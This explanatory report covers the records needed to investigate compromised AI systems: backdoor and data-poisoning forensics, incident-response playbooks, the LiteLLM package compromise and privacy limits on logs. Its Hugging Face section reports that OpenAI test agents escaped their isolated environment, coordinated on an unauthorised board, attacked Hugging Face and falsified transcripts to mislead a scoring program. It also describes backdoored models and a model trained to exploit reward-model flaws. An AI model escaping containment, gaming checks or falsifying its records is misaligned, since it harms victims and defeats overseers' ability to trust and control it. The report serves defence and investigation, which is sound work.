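Using Claude to review records of Claude's development creates a conflict. If one model has a backdoor, a reviewer built from the same weights may have it too. Attackers who can write to a log can also add text meant to mislead the model that reads it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. A developer could do the same with its logs, but it would have to let a competitor's model read them.

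According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether one of the company's draft risk reports misrepresented or left out anything important. The model's review described the section it covered as largely faithful, but part of it as more reassuring than the full record supported. The review also objected that Anthropic had removed an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms, but it also chose the reviewer, controlled its access and decided what to publish.

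Outside reviewers can have the same problem with access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that Anthropic supplied privately, including an internal review and some results from internal monitoring. METR (2026) also reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR could challenge the company's reasoning, but it could not determine from a selection of results whether the underlying logs were complete.

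After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three security incidents, US Rep. Casar's office asked which models and dates those runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that there had been no other incidents. Even a perfect review of those runs could not rule out other incidents if some runs were missing from the set.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Next Web reports that the trust had not done so as of August 2026. Regulators could also receive information too sensitive to publish. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers confidentially send them indicators of insider threats.

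Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with more access than outside reviewers usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, including who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. To check for missing entries, the evaluators would need to read the scheduler, storage and network records directly and choose for themselves which ones to compare.

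## How do investigators use the records after a compromise?

Suppose a customer complains that the support model in the running example sent her to an unfamiliar website after she mentioned a certain product code. The model may have made an ordinary mistake or may have a backdoor. The company has to find out what happened, which of its other models have the same problem and what to do about them. This fictional case draws on CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025).

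### Preserving the evidence

CoSAI recommends that investigators copy the evidence before they switch the model off or restore an older version, because containment can destroy evidence. Restarting the serving program, for example, erases the weights in memory. If someone altered the model only in memory, the file on disk will look normal, and the restart will have erased the proof of tampering.

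CoSAI's list of evidence includes:

- the model's weights, version and settings
- the system prompt and the rest of the configuration
- the requests and the raw answers
- network traffic and calls to other programs
- the state of any database from which the model retrieves documents, and the queries sent to it

Investigators need the raw answers because a model can respond differently to the same request. If the company stored only the customer's question, it might be unable to reproduce the suspicious answer. CoSAI also wants logs from the outside tools and servers that the model used, since the website address could have come from one of them.

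A copy of the 140 GB model costs about $3 a month to store at the earlier price of $20 per terabyte. The company should hash each copy and record who handles it, so it can later show that nobody changed the evidence. It should also suspend automatic log deletion, or the oldest logs will keep disappearing during the investigation.

Investigators can't always make copies first. If malware is stealing passwords, the company should immediately disconnect the machine from the network to stop the theft, but leave it running to preserve the contents of memory.

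### Fixing the exposure window

According to the company's logs, the serving program loaded model 73f2 at 09:25 on 15 September. If the company withdraws it at 16:00 on 5 October, the model will have been in use for a little over 20 days and, at 100,000 requests a day, will have given about two million answers. The company can search the stored requests for the product code to find the few that matter.

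The start of the window depends on the cause. Poisoned data could affect customers only once the model was in service, but a malicious gateway could have stolen passwords from the moment someone installed it. Until the company knows the cause, it should search from the earliest possible start to the latest possible end. The window does not end while any copy is still running, including the quantised copy, 8e15.

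Clocks on different machines may disagree by seconds or minutes, so the combined logs can show events in the wrong order. CoSAI recommends giving each session an identifier that every service records. An investigator can then follow one request through the gateway, the model and its tools without relying on the clocks.

### Tracing forward from the bad component

If the vendor's data is the cause, the company can find everything made from that data by matching input and output hashes.

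| Item | Made from | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered data | Vendor's delivery, a17c | 5be0 |
| Fine-tuned model | Filtered data and the downloaded model | 73f2 |
| Quantised copy | Fine-tuned model | 8e15 |
| 20,000 sample answers | Text written by the quantised copy | 4d6b |
| Small model for a phone app | The sample answers | 91fe |

The small model was trained on a compromised model's output, not on the vendor's data. The company would find it only if the job that generated the answers had logged the compromised model's hash as an input. CoSAI also recommends tracking which user inputs enter later training sets, because an attacker's requests to the support model could become training data for the next one.

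Each model in this table was exposed, but it may not have the backdoor. The filter may have removed the poisoned records, or the small model may not have learned the behaviour. The company should test each model with the product code and keep all of them out of service until it has the results. If it gave copies to partners, it also needs a log of those downloads to know whom to warn.

### Tracing misbehaviour back to its cause

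Investigators often start with a strange answer to a customer's request and don't yet know which component, if any, is bad. The company can then rerun the request under different conditions, starting with the easiest test.

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request to 73f2 through a clean gateway, with the approved prompt | Answers are normal | Gateway, prompt or wrapper |
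| Send the request to the downloaded model, d904 | The same website appears | Downloaded weights |
| Replay the fine-tuning with clean software | The weights differ | Malicious package or replaced checkpoint |
| Fine-tune again without the vendor's data | The website no longer appears | Vendor's data |

Investigators need to run each test several times. If the compromised model recommends the website 70% of the time, one normal answer proves little, but the model would give ten normal answers in a row only about six times in a million.

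These tests depend on records from every earlier stage. The company might not be able to reproduce the behaviour without the exact request, and it could not leave the vendor's records out of the tests unless it had a separate copy of them.

### Finding the poisoned records

Knowing that the vendor's data caused the problem still leaves 200,000 records to search. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a way to do this for classifiers, starting from an input that the model got wrong. Their method works as follows:

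1. It groups the training examples by how they affect the model's parameters.
2. It makes the model unlearn one group and checks whether the error becomes weaker.
3. If the error is as strong as before, it treats that group as innocent and discards it.
4. It divides the remaining examples again and repeats the test until it can discard no more.

Shan and colleagues tested this method on image and malware classifiers. The method needs the misclassified input, the model and the training data, so a developer that deleted its data after training could not use it.

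Language models are harder to investigate because an answer can be wrong in many ways and may look nothing like the training text that caused it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which searches a model's full training data for passages that match its answer word for word. If the poisoned records contained the website's address, a search like this would find them quickly. It would miss records that led to the same behaviour through different wording, and a match does not prove that the passage caused the answer.

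*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for tracing attacks on models that look up documents before they answer. The system retrieves documents for the affected question, has a language model judge which ones are poisoned, and repeats the process to find others. This search is much smaller than a search of training data because only retrieved documents could have influenced the answer in this way.

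Kaneko's 2026 method, which reconstructs a trigger rule from labelled examples, could help the company find the records that follow the rule. *UTrace* (2024) scores each contributor's responsibility for an error in a model that several organisations train together without revealing their data to one another. Those scores might be enough for a company deciding which supplier to drop, but the supplier would still have to find the bad records.

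In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Four teams then investigated the trained model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not.

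The result supports giving investigators access to training data, but it comes from a single model, and only one team worked without access. The task was also easier than many real investigations would be, because an attacker who plants a backdoor has no reason to document it. Here, some of the training documents openly described the reward model's flaws, so a team could find them with a text search.

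### The data-poisoning playbook

CoSAI's framework includes sample playbooks, which are machine-readable lists of steps for responding to particular attacks. The one for poisoned training data has only two:

1. A program scans the dataset for unusual labels or changes in the distribution of the data.
2. A person reviews the anomaly scores and decides whether poisoning is likely.

The playbook then ends. Its preset anomaly threshold is 0.85, but CoSAI does not explain where that number comes from or how often it would cause false alarms. Poisoned records that look ordinary could pass the scan, and the playbook has no instruction to check who supplied the records or when they arrived.

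The poisoning playbook has no containment or recovery steps, although CoSAI (2025) promised both in every playbook when it announced the framework. By contrast, the playbook for malicious text in an agent's memory includes steps to isolate the session, alert a response team, analyse the entry and remove it. A company that uses the poisoning playbook will have to add its own steps for finding affected models and taking them out of service.

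### Rolling back, retraining or withdrawing the model

In the main body of its framework, CoSAI recommends removing poisoned data, rolling back to a secure version of the model, or retraining from a trusted starting point. The right choice depends on the cause.

| Cause | Roll back | Retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious gateway | Reinstall a clean gateway and replace every exposed key | Unnecessary if the model's hash still matches |
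| Vendor's data | Use an earlier model that did not learn from a17c | Start from d904 and leave out the bad records |
| Downloaded weights | Use a model with a different origin | Start from another base model |
| Replaced checkpoint | Use an earlier model, or a checkpoint from before the replacement | Repeat the rest of the job |

If the company also used a17c in its previous release, rolling back to that release would restore the backdoor. The company should therefore trace the older model's lineage before putting it into service.

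*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that further training may not remove a backdoor. It is safer to restart from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the first poisoned record, and the logged data order would show when that happened.

Restarting training from before the first poisoned record may save very little time, however. If 250 poisoned records are scattered at random through the company's 200 training steps, there is a 71% chance that the first step contains one. In a pretraining run of 65,000 steps with 250 poisoned documents, the first would appear around step 260 on average. If the run took 60 days, restarting from that point would save about six hours.

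If the company cannot find the cause and has no older model that it trusts, it should withdraw the service. Someone should be given the authority to make that decision before an incident happens. In CoSAI's example, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, engineers carry it out and lawyers advise. Before returning the model to service, the company should run its usual tests and try to reproduce the original attack.

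### LiteLLM: finding out whether you were affected

After LiteLLM was compromised on 24 March 2026, many organisations faced a simpler version of this problem. They knew that releases 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were bad, but they needed more than one record to determine whether any of their machines had installed them.

| Record | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version now installed | The machine has a bad release | A bad release that someone has since replaced |
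| Lock file | The application should have installed a different release | Tools installed outside the application |
| Build log | A job installed a bad release, and when | Jobs whose logs have expired |
| Container image records | An image contains a bad release | Packages added after the image started |
| Files on disk | The machine has the start-up file from 1.82.8 | Release 1.82.7, which did not include that file |
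| Network log | The machine contacted the attackers' servers | What the malware sent, because it encrypted the data |

Many users had never chosen to install LiteLLM. The LiteLLM team warned that agent frameworks and other tools could have installed it as a dependency, so a list of only the packages engineers requested would be incomplete. Investigators can automatically compare a full list of installed packages with OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), a security advisory that gives the affected versions in a machine-readable format.

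The build-log scripts that LiteLLM shared had a weakness besides their preset hours. As published, they search for the package name, one hyphen or equals sign, and then the version. They find "litellm-1.82.8", which the standard Python installer prints, but miss "litellm==1.82.8", the form that the popular installer uv uses, so they could report an affected job as clean. Anyone who used the scripts should have tested them first on a log line they knew should match.

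Users also had to decide which hours to search. All the published times start at 10:39 UTC, but they end at different points.

| Source | End of the period |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM's estimate of how long the releases were available | About 11:19 |
| PyPI's time from upload to quarantine | About 13:11 |
| NHS Digital's time of quarantine | 13:38 |
| LiteLLM's advice on who might be affected | 16:00 |

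PyPI ran the registry, so its figure is probably the best evidence of when the downloads stopped. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* is an alert to health organisations, and its later time could reflect a different stage of the response. An investigator should still search the records up to at least 16:00, because this takes little extra work and some organisations keep their own copies of packages, which may have remained available after the PyPI downloads stopped.

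Quarantine also did not end the exposure for everyone. A container image built at noon that day still contained the malware a week later, and the malware would run each time someone started the image. Organisations had to find those images in their build records and replace them.

Network logs could confirm that the malware had contacted its operators. LiteLLM first listed one address to search for, which resembled its own, and added a second on 26 March. An organisation that had searched its logs on 25 March therefore needed to search again for the second address. Finding neither address did not rule out theft if the organisation did not log all outgoing traffic.

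Affected users therefore had to replace their passwords and keys without waiting for proof of theft. LiteLLM also told them to delete the malicious start-up file immediately and keep relevant evidence if their security team was investigating. Copying the file before deleting it, in line with CoSAI's sequence, would be safer.

The number of victims is unknown. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave an early count of over 40,000 downloads, about a third of PyPI's later figure. Neither figure measures how many organisations were affected, because one automated build system can download the same package hundreds of times.

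An organisation that searched only for the two LiteLLM versions could also have missed a related compromise. According to PyPI, the same campaign put malware in Telnyx, another Python package, and the malware stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes. The organisation would have had to search again for Telnyx. Meanwhile, LiteLLM's maintainers hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to examine how the attackers had got into the build and publishing process.

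### Hugging Face: three reconstructions of one intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was harder to reconstruct because the evidence was spread across several organisations. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, running them as agents in an environment meant to isolate them. Some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

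Three groups published accounts based on different records.

| Investigators | Main records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its platform logs and some of the agents' logs from an outside machine | The agents' reasoning and, at first, the identity of the models |
| OpenAI | Security alerts, files from its internal systems and records of the test runs | At first, any link to Hugging Face |
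| Researchers from METR and Redwood Research | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts | Some communications and the exact times of events |

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the fuller timeline that Hugging Face published after its first disclosure. The timeline groups about 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters, spanning 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

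Hugging Face needed the agents' logs as well as its own to build that timeline. The agents had worked from a machine outside both companies, and Hugging Face retrieved some of those logs from it while stopping the intrusion. Hugging Face then matched the commands in them to events on its own platform. Attackers do not usually leave such a detailed record where the victim can get it.

Hugging Face used a language model to analyse the events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

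OpenAI and Hugging Face did not know at first that they were investigating the same event. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an account at a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also seen the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its logs. These matches connected the two investigations within a day of the alert.

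OpenAI had received warnings earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test. Staff decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, they found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages. OpenAI took the store offline and made some repairs, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

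### What they checked about models and datasets

Hugging Face users most needed to know whether the agents had changed any models or datasets that other people would download. The company's first disclosure reported no evidence of changes to these or to Spaces, the applications hosted on the site. Hugging Face also said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean.

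The disclosure does not explain how the company made these checks. "No evidence of tampering" is also a weaker claim than "verified clean", especially if some logs were missing. A user who had downloaded a model before 9 July could check independently by comparing that copy's hash with the current file's hash. The two should match unless the publisher had updated the model.

The later timeline, as Schneier quotes it, says the agents accessed five customer datasets that appeared connected to the tests and their solutions. They also read records of search queries to the dataset server, but affected no other public models, datasets or packages. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. With that much access, investigators would have needed to check more than the public files. According to SANS's *SEC536*,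 a training course on attacks against AI systems, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

OpenAI's own supply chain was also at risk. An agent replaced a trusted container image in the company's package store with one that it controlled. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other job had downloaded or run the new image. The best evidence of whether any job had done so would come from the machines that might have run it. Agents had also obtained administrator access to the package store, so they might have been able to alter its logs.

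### What was missing from the transcripts

METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Platform logs could record which files an agent opened, but not why. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, and concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

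Still, the transcripts were not fully reliable. Agents had looked for ways to falsify them because they believed the scoring program would check how they reached their answers. Some made a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Comparing the transcripts with independent logs from the machines that received the commands could expose such changes.

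The researchers also had to reconstruct the timestamps, which may contain small errors, and OpenAI's datasets left out a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI provided more transcripts after the researchers pointed out that an earlier set was incomplete. There was too much text for three people to read, so they used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

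Wijk and colleagues also did not examine the earlier training incidents, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's response, so the public still depends mostly on OpenAI's account of its own records for those parts. The investigators had no chance to check OpenAI's report before it was published.

### Records that expire before anyone needs them

Both cases came to light within days, so most of the logs still existed. Poisoned training data can go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose a developer collects data in January 2025, trains a model on it in June and releases the model in December. In June 2026, someone discovers a backdoor.

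| Record | Date | Age at discovery | Kept for 6 months | Kept for 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection log | January 2025 | 17 months | Deleted | Available |
| Training log | June 2025 | 12 months | Deleted | Available |
| Release log | December 2025 | 6 months | About to expire | Available |

The EU AI Act's logging articles require logs to be kept for at least six months, and the withdrawn US memorandum required a total of 30 months. Under the six-month period, the developer deleted the collection log in July 2025, five months before it released the model, so nobody outside the company could have reported the problem in time to save the log.

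The retention period has to cover all three delays:

5 months from collection to training + 6 months to release + 6 months to discovery = 17 months.

If the developer reused the same data to train a second model in June 2026 and discovered the poison a year later, the collection log would be 29 months old. Even a 30-month retention period would then leave only a few weeks to find and copy the log.

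CoSAI advises developers to set retention goals when they design the system. For training data, it would make sense to start the retention period when the last model trained on the data leaves service, rather than when the data arrives. The developer would need lineage records to know when that happens, and would have to keep those records at least as long as the collection logs.

Without the collection log, the developer can still find every model that used the poisoned file if it has the dataset and the hashes from training. But it can no longer tell who posted the documents or search for others from the same account, so it could remove the 250 documents it knew about and miss another 250 from the same person.

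Storage is rarely a good reason to delete these logs early. If the source, account, time and hash take up 200 bytes per document, the log for a dataset of 260 million documents would take up 52 GB. Keeping it for 30 months would cost about $31 at the price given earlier.

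## What do the records cost in privacy?

Many of the logs that help investigators also contain information that users, people named in the training data, or the company itself would want kept private. Investigators need the full text only for some kinds of tampering.

| Sensitive content | When investigators need it in full | When a hash or metadata is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts and the model's outputs | To find an unknown trigger, reproduce a strange answer or recompute a request | To detect swapped weights or a bad gateway release; to count the requests in an exposure window |
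| Personal data in training records, including authors' names and accounts | To look for poison or replay the training | To detect a file that changed after delivery; to group documents by author |
| Trade secrets in pipeline logs, such as data sources, mixture weights and filter rules | To find which setting someone changed or repeat a job | To prove to an outside auditor that nothing has changed since a given date |

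Investigating compromised software rarely requires reading users' messages. On 31 March 2026, a job that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library. The job had access to the signing certificate, which customers rely on to confirm that an application comes from OpenAI. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran. Investigators can reach such a conclusion from package versions and the times of build steps.

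A backdoor's trigger may appear only in a user's request, so operators may need to log requests to find it. CoSAI advises them to log both the text of each request and who made it. It also recommends privacy controls, because these logs can reveal who asked a chatbot about an illness or a divorce.

### Leaks and court orders

In January 2025 the security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public systems and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. Wiz counted more than a million log entries in one table, the oldest from 6 January, with chats and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. The exposure also made the logs less reliable as evidence, because any visitor could have changed or deleted entries. An operator can remove secret keys from its logs without hindering an investigation much, since a short identifier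 for each key is enough to trace its use.

Leaked metadata can also cause harm. OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, to measure use of the website where developers manage their accounts. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an intruder had copied some of its data, and it gave OpenAI the affected dataset 16 days later. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords or keys. OpenAI warned of phishing and stopped using Mixpanel. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, such as people who had contacted its help centre. Phishing is a supply-chain risk because an attacker can use a stolen developer account to publish a malicious package.

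Courts can force a company to keep logs it would otherwise delete, or to hand them over. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. Law360 (2025) reports that in June District Judge Sidney Stein refused to lift the order despite the company's privacy objections. The duty to preserve new chats ended in September, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved under the order.

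The publishers also wanted to read the logs. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that they asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, out of tens of billions. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' works. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere", but thought that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order would safeguard those interests.

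Techdirt, in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, objected that nobody had asked or notified the users, and doubted that anonymisation would keep their chats private. In 2006, AOL replaced users' names with numbers before it published about 20 million search queries, but New York Times reporters still identified one woman from her searches.

The latest reported ruling on the logs came on 9 March 2026, when Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Wang also ordered the two sides to agree on how to remove identifying details, according to the order as quoted on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

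In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs, among other things (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI replied in August that it had not violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The underlying copyright question was still before Stein in November, when he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). A company that keeps chats for security has to expect that someone may demand them for another purpose, although none of this litigation concerns tampering.

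### Why a plain hash does not hide a phone number

Replacing a phone number with its hash seems to hide it, because nobody knows how to run SHA-256 backwards. But there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so an attacker can hash every one until the result matches. A computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second would take at most

10,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes. A modern graphics card could do it in a few seconds.

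The same attack works on any value with few possibilities. If a training job mixes three data sources in whole percentages, there are only 5,151 possible mixtures. A competitor who had the hash and knew the format of the settings file could find the right mixture almost instantly.

A keyed hash prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation. The standard method, HMAC, is

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ a) + H((k ⊕ b) + m)),

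where k is the key, m is the phone number, and a and b are fixed, public constants. H and the plus sign have the same meaning as in the hash chain, and ⊕ flips the bits of the key wherever the constant has a 1. The attacker can still list all ten billion phone numbers, but can't calculate their codes without the key. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try.

The same number always produces the same code under one key, so an investigator can still see that one customer sent 300 suspicious requests. The operator has to store the key away from the log, because an attacker who steals both can again recover the numbers from the codes in 17 minutes. Changing the key every month and destroying the old one limits the damage from a theft, but investigators can then no longer connect a customer's requests from different months.

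Merkle logs need a similar precaution. To check entry 2 in the four-entry log described earlier, an auditor receives the hash of entry 1. If entry 1 contained only a date and a phone number, the auditor could guess its contents. To prevent this, the company can add a random 32-byte value to each entry before hashing it and reveal that value only to people allowed to see the entry.

### Erasure and permanent logs

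The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as they need it. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. A permanent log that contains personal data conflicts with both the limit on retention and the right to erasure.

The right to erasure has exceptions, such as when a company needs the data for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep it. The EU AI Act's minimum retention periods will create such a duty for some logs. Under GDPR, network security is also a legitimate reason to process personal data. A company can therefore justify keeping a security log, but it must also justify which fields it records and how long it keeps them. In 2021, CNIL, the French data protection authority, recommended that organisations normally keep logs of access to their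 systems for six months to a year, or longer if they can justify it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed append-only records in its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains. A blockchain is an append-only log copied across many computers. The EDPB says that hashed or encrypted personal data can still be personal data, and that organisations can't excuse themselves by saying their technology makes erasure impossible. It advises them to avoid putting personal data on the chain. They can store the data elsewhere and put only a proof on the chain, such as a keyed hash. CNIL, the French regulator, accepted in its 2018 guidance that destroying the key or the original data can come close to erasure.

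A company's own Merkle log is easier to manage than a blockchain because the company controls the copies. Suppose a customer asks the company in the running example to erase entry 1. The company deletes the entry and its random value from ordinary storage but leaves the hash in the log. Nobody can recover the entry from that hash. The root stays the same, so an auditor can still verify the other three entries.

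A dishonest administrator could destroy an incriminating log entry and claim that someone had requested its erasure. The company should therefore log each erasure with the time, the approver and the request number. Someone outside the administrator's team should check that the requests are real.

Erasure also interferes with replaying a training run. The company's fine-tuning job used 1,000 records at each of its 200 steps. If the company later erases one record, it can't exactly repeat the step that used it, but it could still replay the rest with a checkpoint from just after that step. If 2,000 people had their records erased, nearly every step would be missing about ten records, and an exact replay would be impossible. Removing names before training avoids much of this problem, because the company then has fewer reasons to erase the records.

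The Australian Signals Directorate recommends removing unnecessary data and anonymising the rest where possible. It also suggests replacing sensitive records with synthetic ones, though the developer then has to track the origin of the model that generates them.

Keyed hashes may make it easier to share logs with an outside auditor. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data without direct identifiers may not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people in it. The company that holds the key would still have to treat the data as personal.

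### How long to keep the text

The main argument for long retention is that backdoors can be discovered long after release. If the company discovers a trigger 180 days after release and has kept 30 days of requests, it can search only the last sixth of that period. If an attacker used the trigger once, on a random day, there would be an 83% chance that the record had already been deleted. Old text can also help after an unexpected failure, as Anthropic's raw transcripts did when its safety logs turned out to be incomplete.

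The argument for keeping no text is that nobody can steal, demand or misuse what has been deleted. Deletion also protects users from curious employees and later changes in company policy. At 100,000 requests a day, a 30-day log contains 3 million requests and a two-year log contains 73 million. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that AI systems attract attackers because they collect and retain so much data, which is often personal.

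The evidence for harm from stored chats is stronger than the evidence for attacks that only old chats could reveal. DeepSeek's exposed database is well documented, while the best-known claim of poisoned training data, also about DeepSeek, remains unproven. It makes sense to keep hashes, software versions and job records for years, but delete most prompts and answers within weeks or months. Prompts and answers from a model that writes code or controls other software may be worth keeping longer, because one request that triggers hidden behavior could do much more damage.

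### What each compromise loses

Short retention works best with a hold, an instruction that suspends deletion during an investigation. The support model in the running example entered service on 15 September, and the customer complained on 5 October, so a 30-day log would still contain every request. If the complaint had come on 15 January, the first three months of requests would have been deleted before a hold could begin. The hold should cover only the models and dates under suspicion, because a broad one can preserve many unrelated records, as the 2025 order on ChatGPT did.

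Redaction removes names, numbers and other identifying details but keeps the rest of the text. It can also remove the trigger, because the company's backdoor responds to a product code, which an automatic filter might mistake for an account number. The stored request would then look harmless, and running it again would produce a normal answer. Replacing each number with a keyed hash instead would at least show that the same code appeared in every strange conversation.

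Too much redaction can make a log nearly useless. In January 2026, Judge Wang called OpenAI's redaction of the 20 million chats "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo it and remove less, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026).

An operator can also encrypt each user's text with a different key and destroy that key when the user asks for erasure. This makes the text unreadable even in backups and write-once storage, as long as no copy of the key survives. At 32 bytes each, 100 million keys would take up only 3.2 GB. But an attacker who has sent triggered requests could also ask for erasure to destroy the evidence. GDPR normally allows a month to respond, which gives the operator time to check whether the account is under investigation.

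Encryption also makes searches slower and riskier, because investigators looking for a trigger across all users have to decrypt everyone's text. The operator should require two people to approve such a search and should log every use of the keys.

Aggregate analysis lets analysts look for patterns across conversations without seeing individual ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this. A Claude model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries together. Claude then writes a description of each group that leaves out private details, and the system discards groups that represent too few users or conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

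That last filter seriously limits Clio's ability to find backdoors. Ten triggered requests among 100 million would probably join a larger group of similar chats or form a group too small to appear. Clio would have a better chance of finding a backdoor that affected thousands of ordinary users, such as one that slanted advice on a common subject. Investigators would still need some of the original text to confirm what had happened.

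Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store a business customer's prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer such terms to some customers. The provider then can't search old requests for a trigger, so a customer that wants that option has to keep its own copy. With each answer, the provider could return a signed receipt giving the hash of the loaded weights and the software version. It could also return a fingerprint of the model's activations, like the one TOPLOC uses. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model could then check a suspicious answer later, even though the provider had kept no text.

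### Private Cloud Compute

Apple has gone furthest in designing a service around keeping no user content. Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Outsiders can check which software the servers run, but nobody can look up what users asked. A request goes through these steps:

1. Apple publishes the measurements (hashes) of each software release in a transparency log and makes the software available for researchers to inspect.
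2. Each server's hardware measures the software it starts and signs the result.
3. The user's device checks that the measurements appear in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it.
4. The server sends its answer and deletes the request.

Apple's staff cannot log in to a running server remotely, and the servers have no general-purpose logging. Logs and metrics can leave a server only if Apple has defined and reviewed their type in advance. When a server restarts, it discards the key to its stored data, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

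| Tampering | Would the published measurements help to expose it? |
|---|---|
| Someone installs unpublished software on a server | Yes, and users' devices would refuse to send requests to it |
| Someone replaces the model's weights on a server | Yes, if the measurements cover the weights |
| Apple releases software that contains malicious code | Only if a researcher finds the code in the published release |
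| Poisoned training data planted a backdoor before release | No, because the measurements match the poisoned model |
| Someone forges the measurements by attacking the hardware | No |

The transparency log also helps investigators date part of the exposure window. If a researcher finds malicious code in a release, the log shows when Apple published it, and investigators can later establish when servers stopped using it. But Apple could not search old requests to find out who had triggered a backdoor. It might not know whom to warn, because requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's IP address.

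Some of the evidence stays on the user's device. An iPhone can keep a report of the requests it has sent to Private Cloud Compute, covering the last 15 minutes or seven days, depending on the setting. A user who gets a strange answer can export that report and give it to an investigator, but only if they notice the problem before the entries expire.
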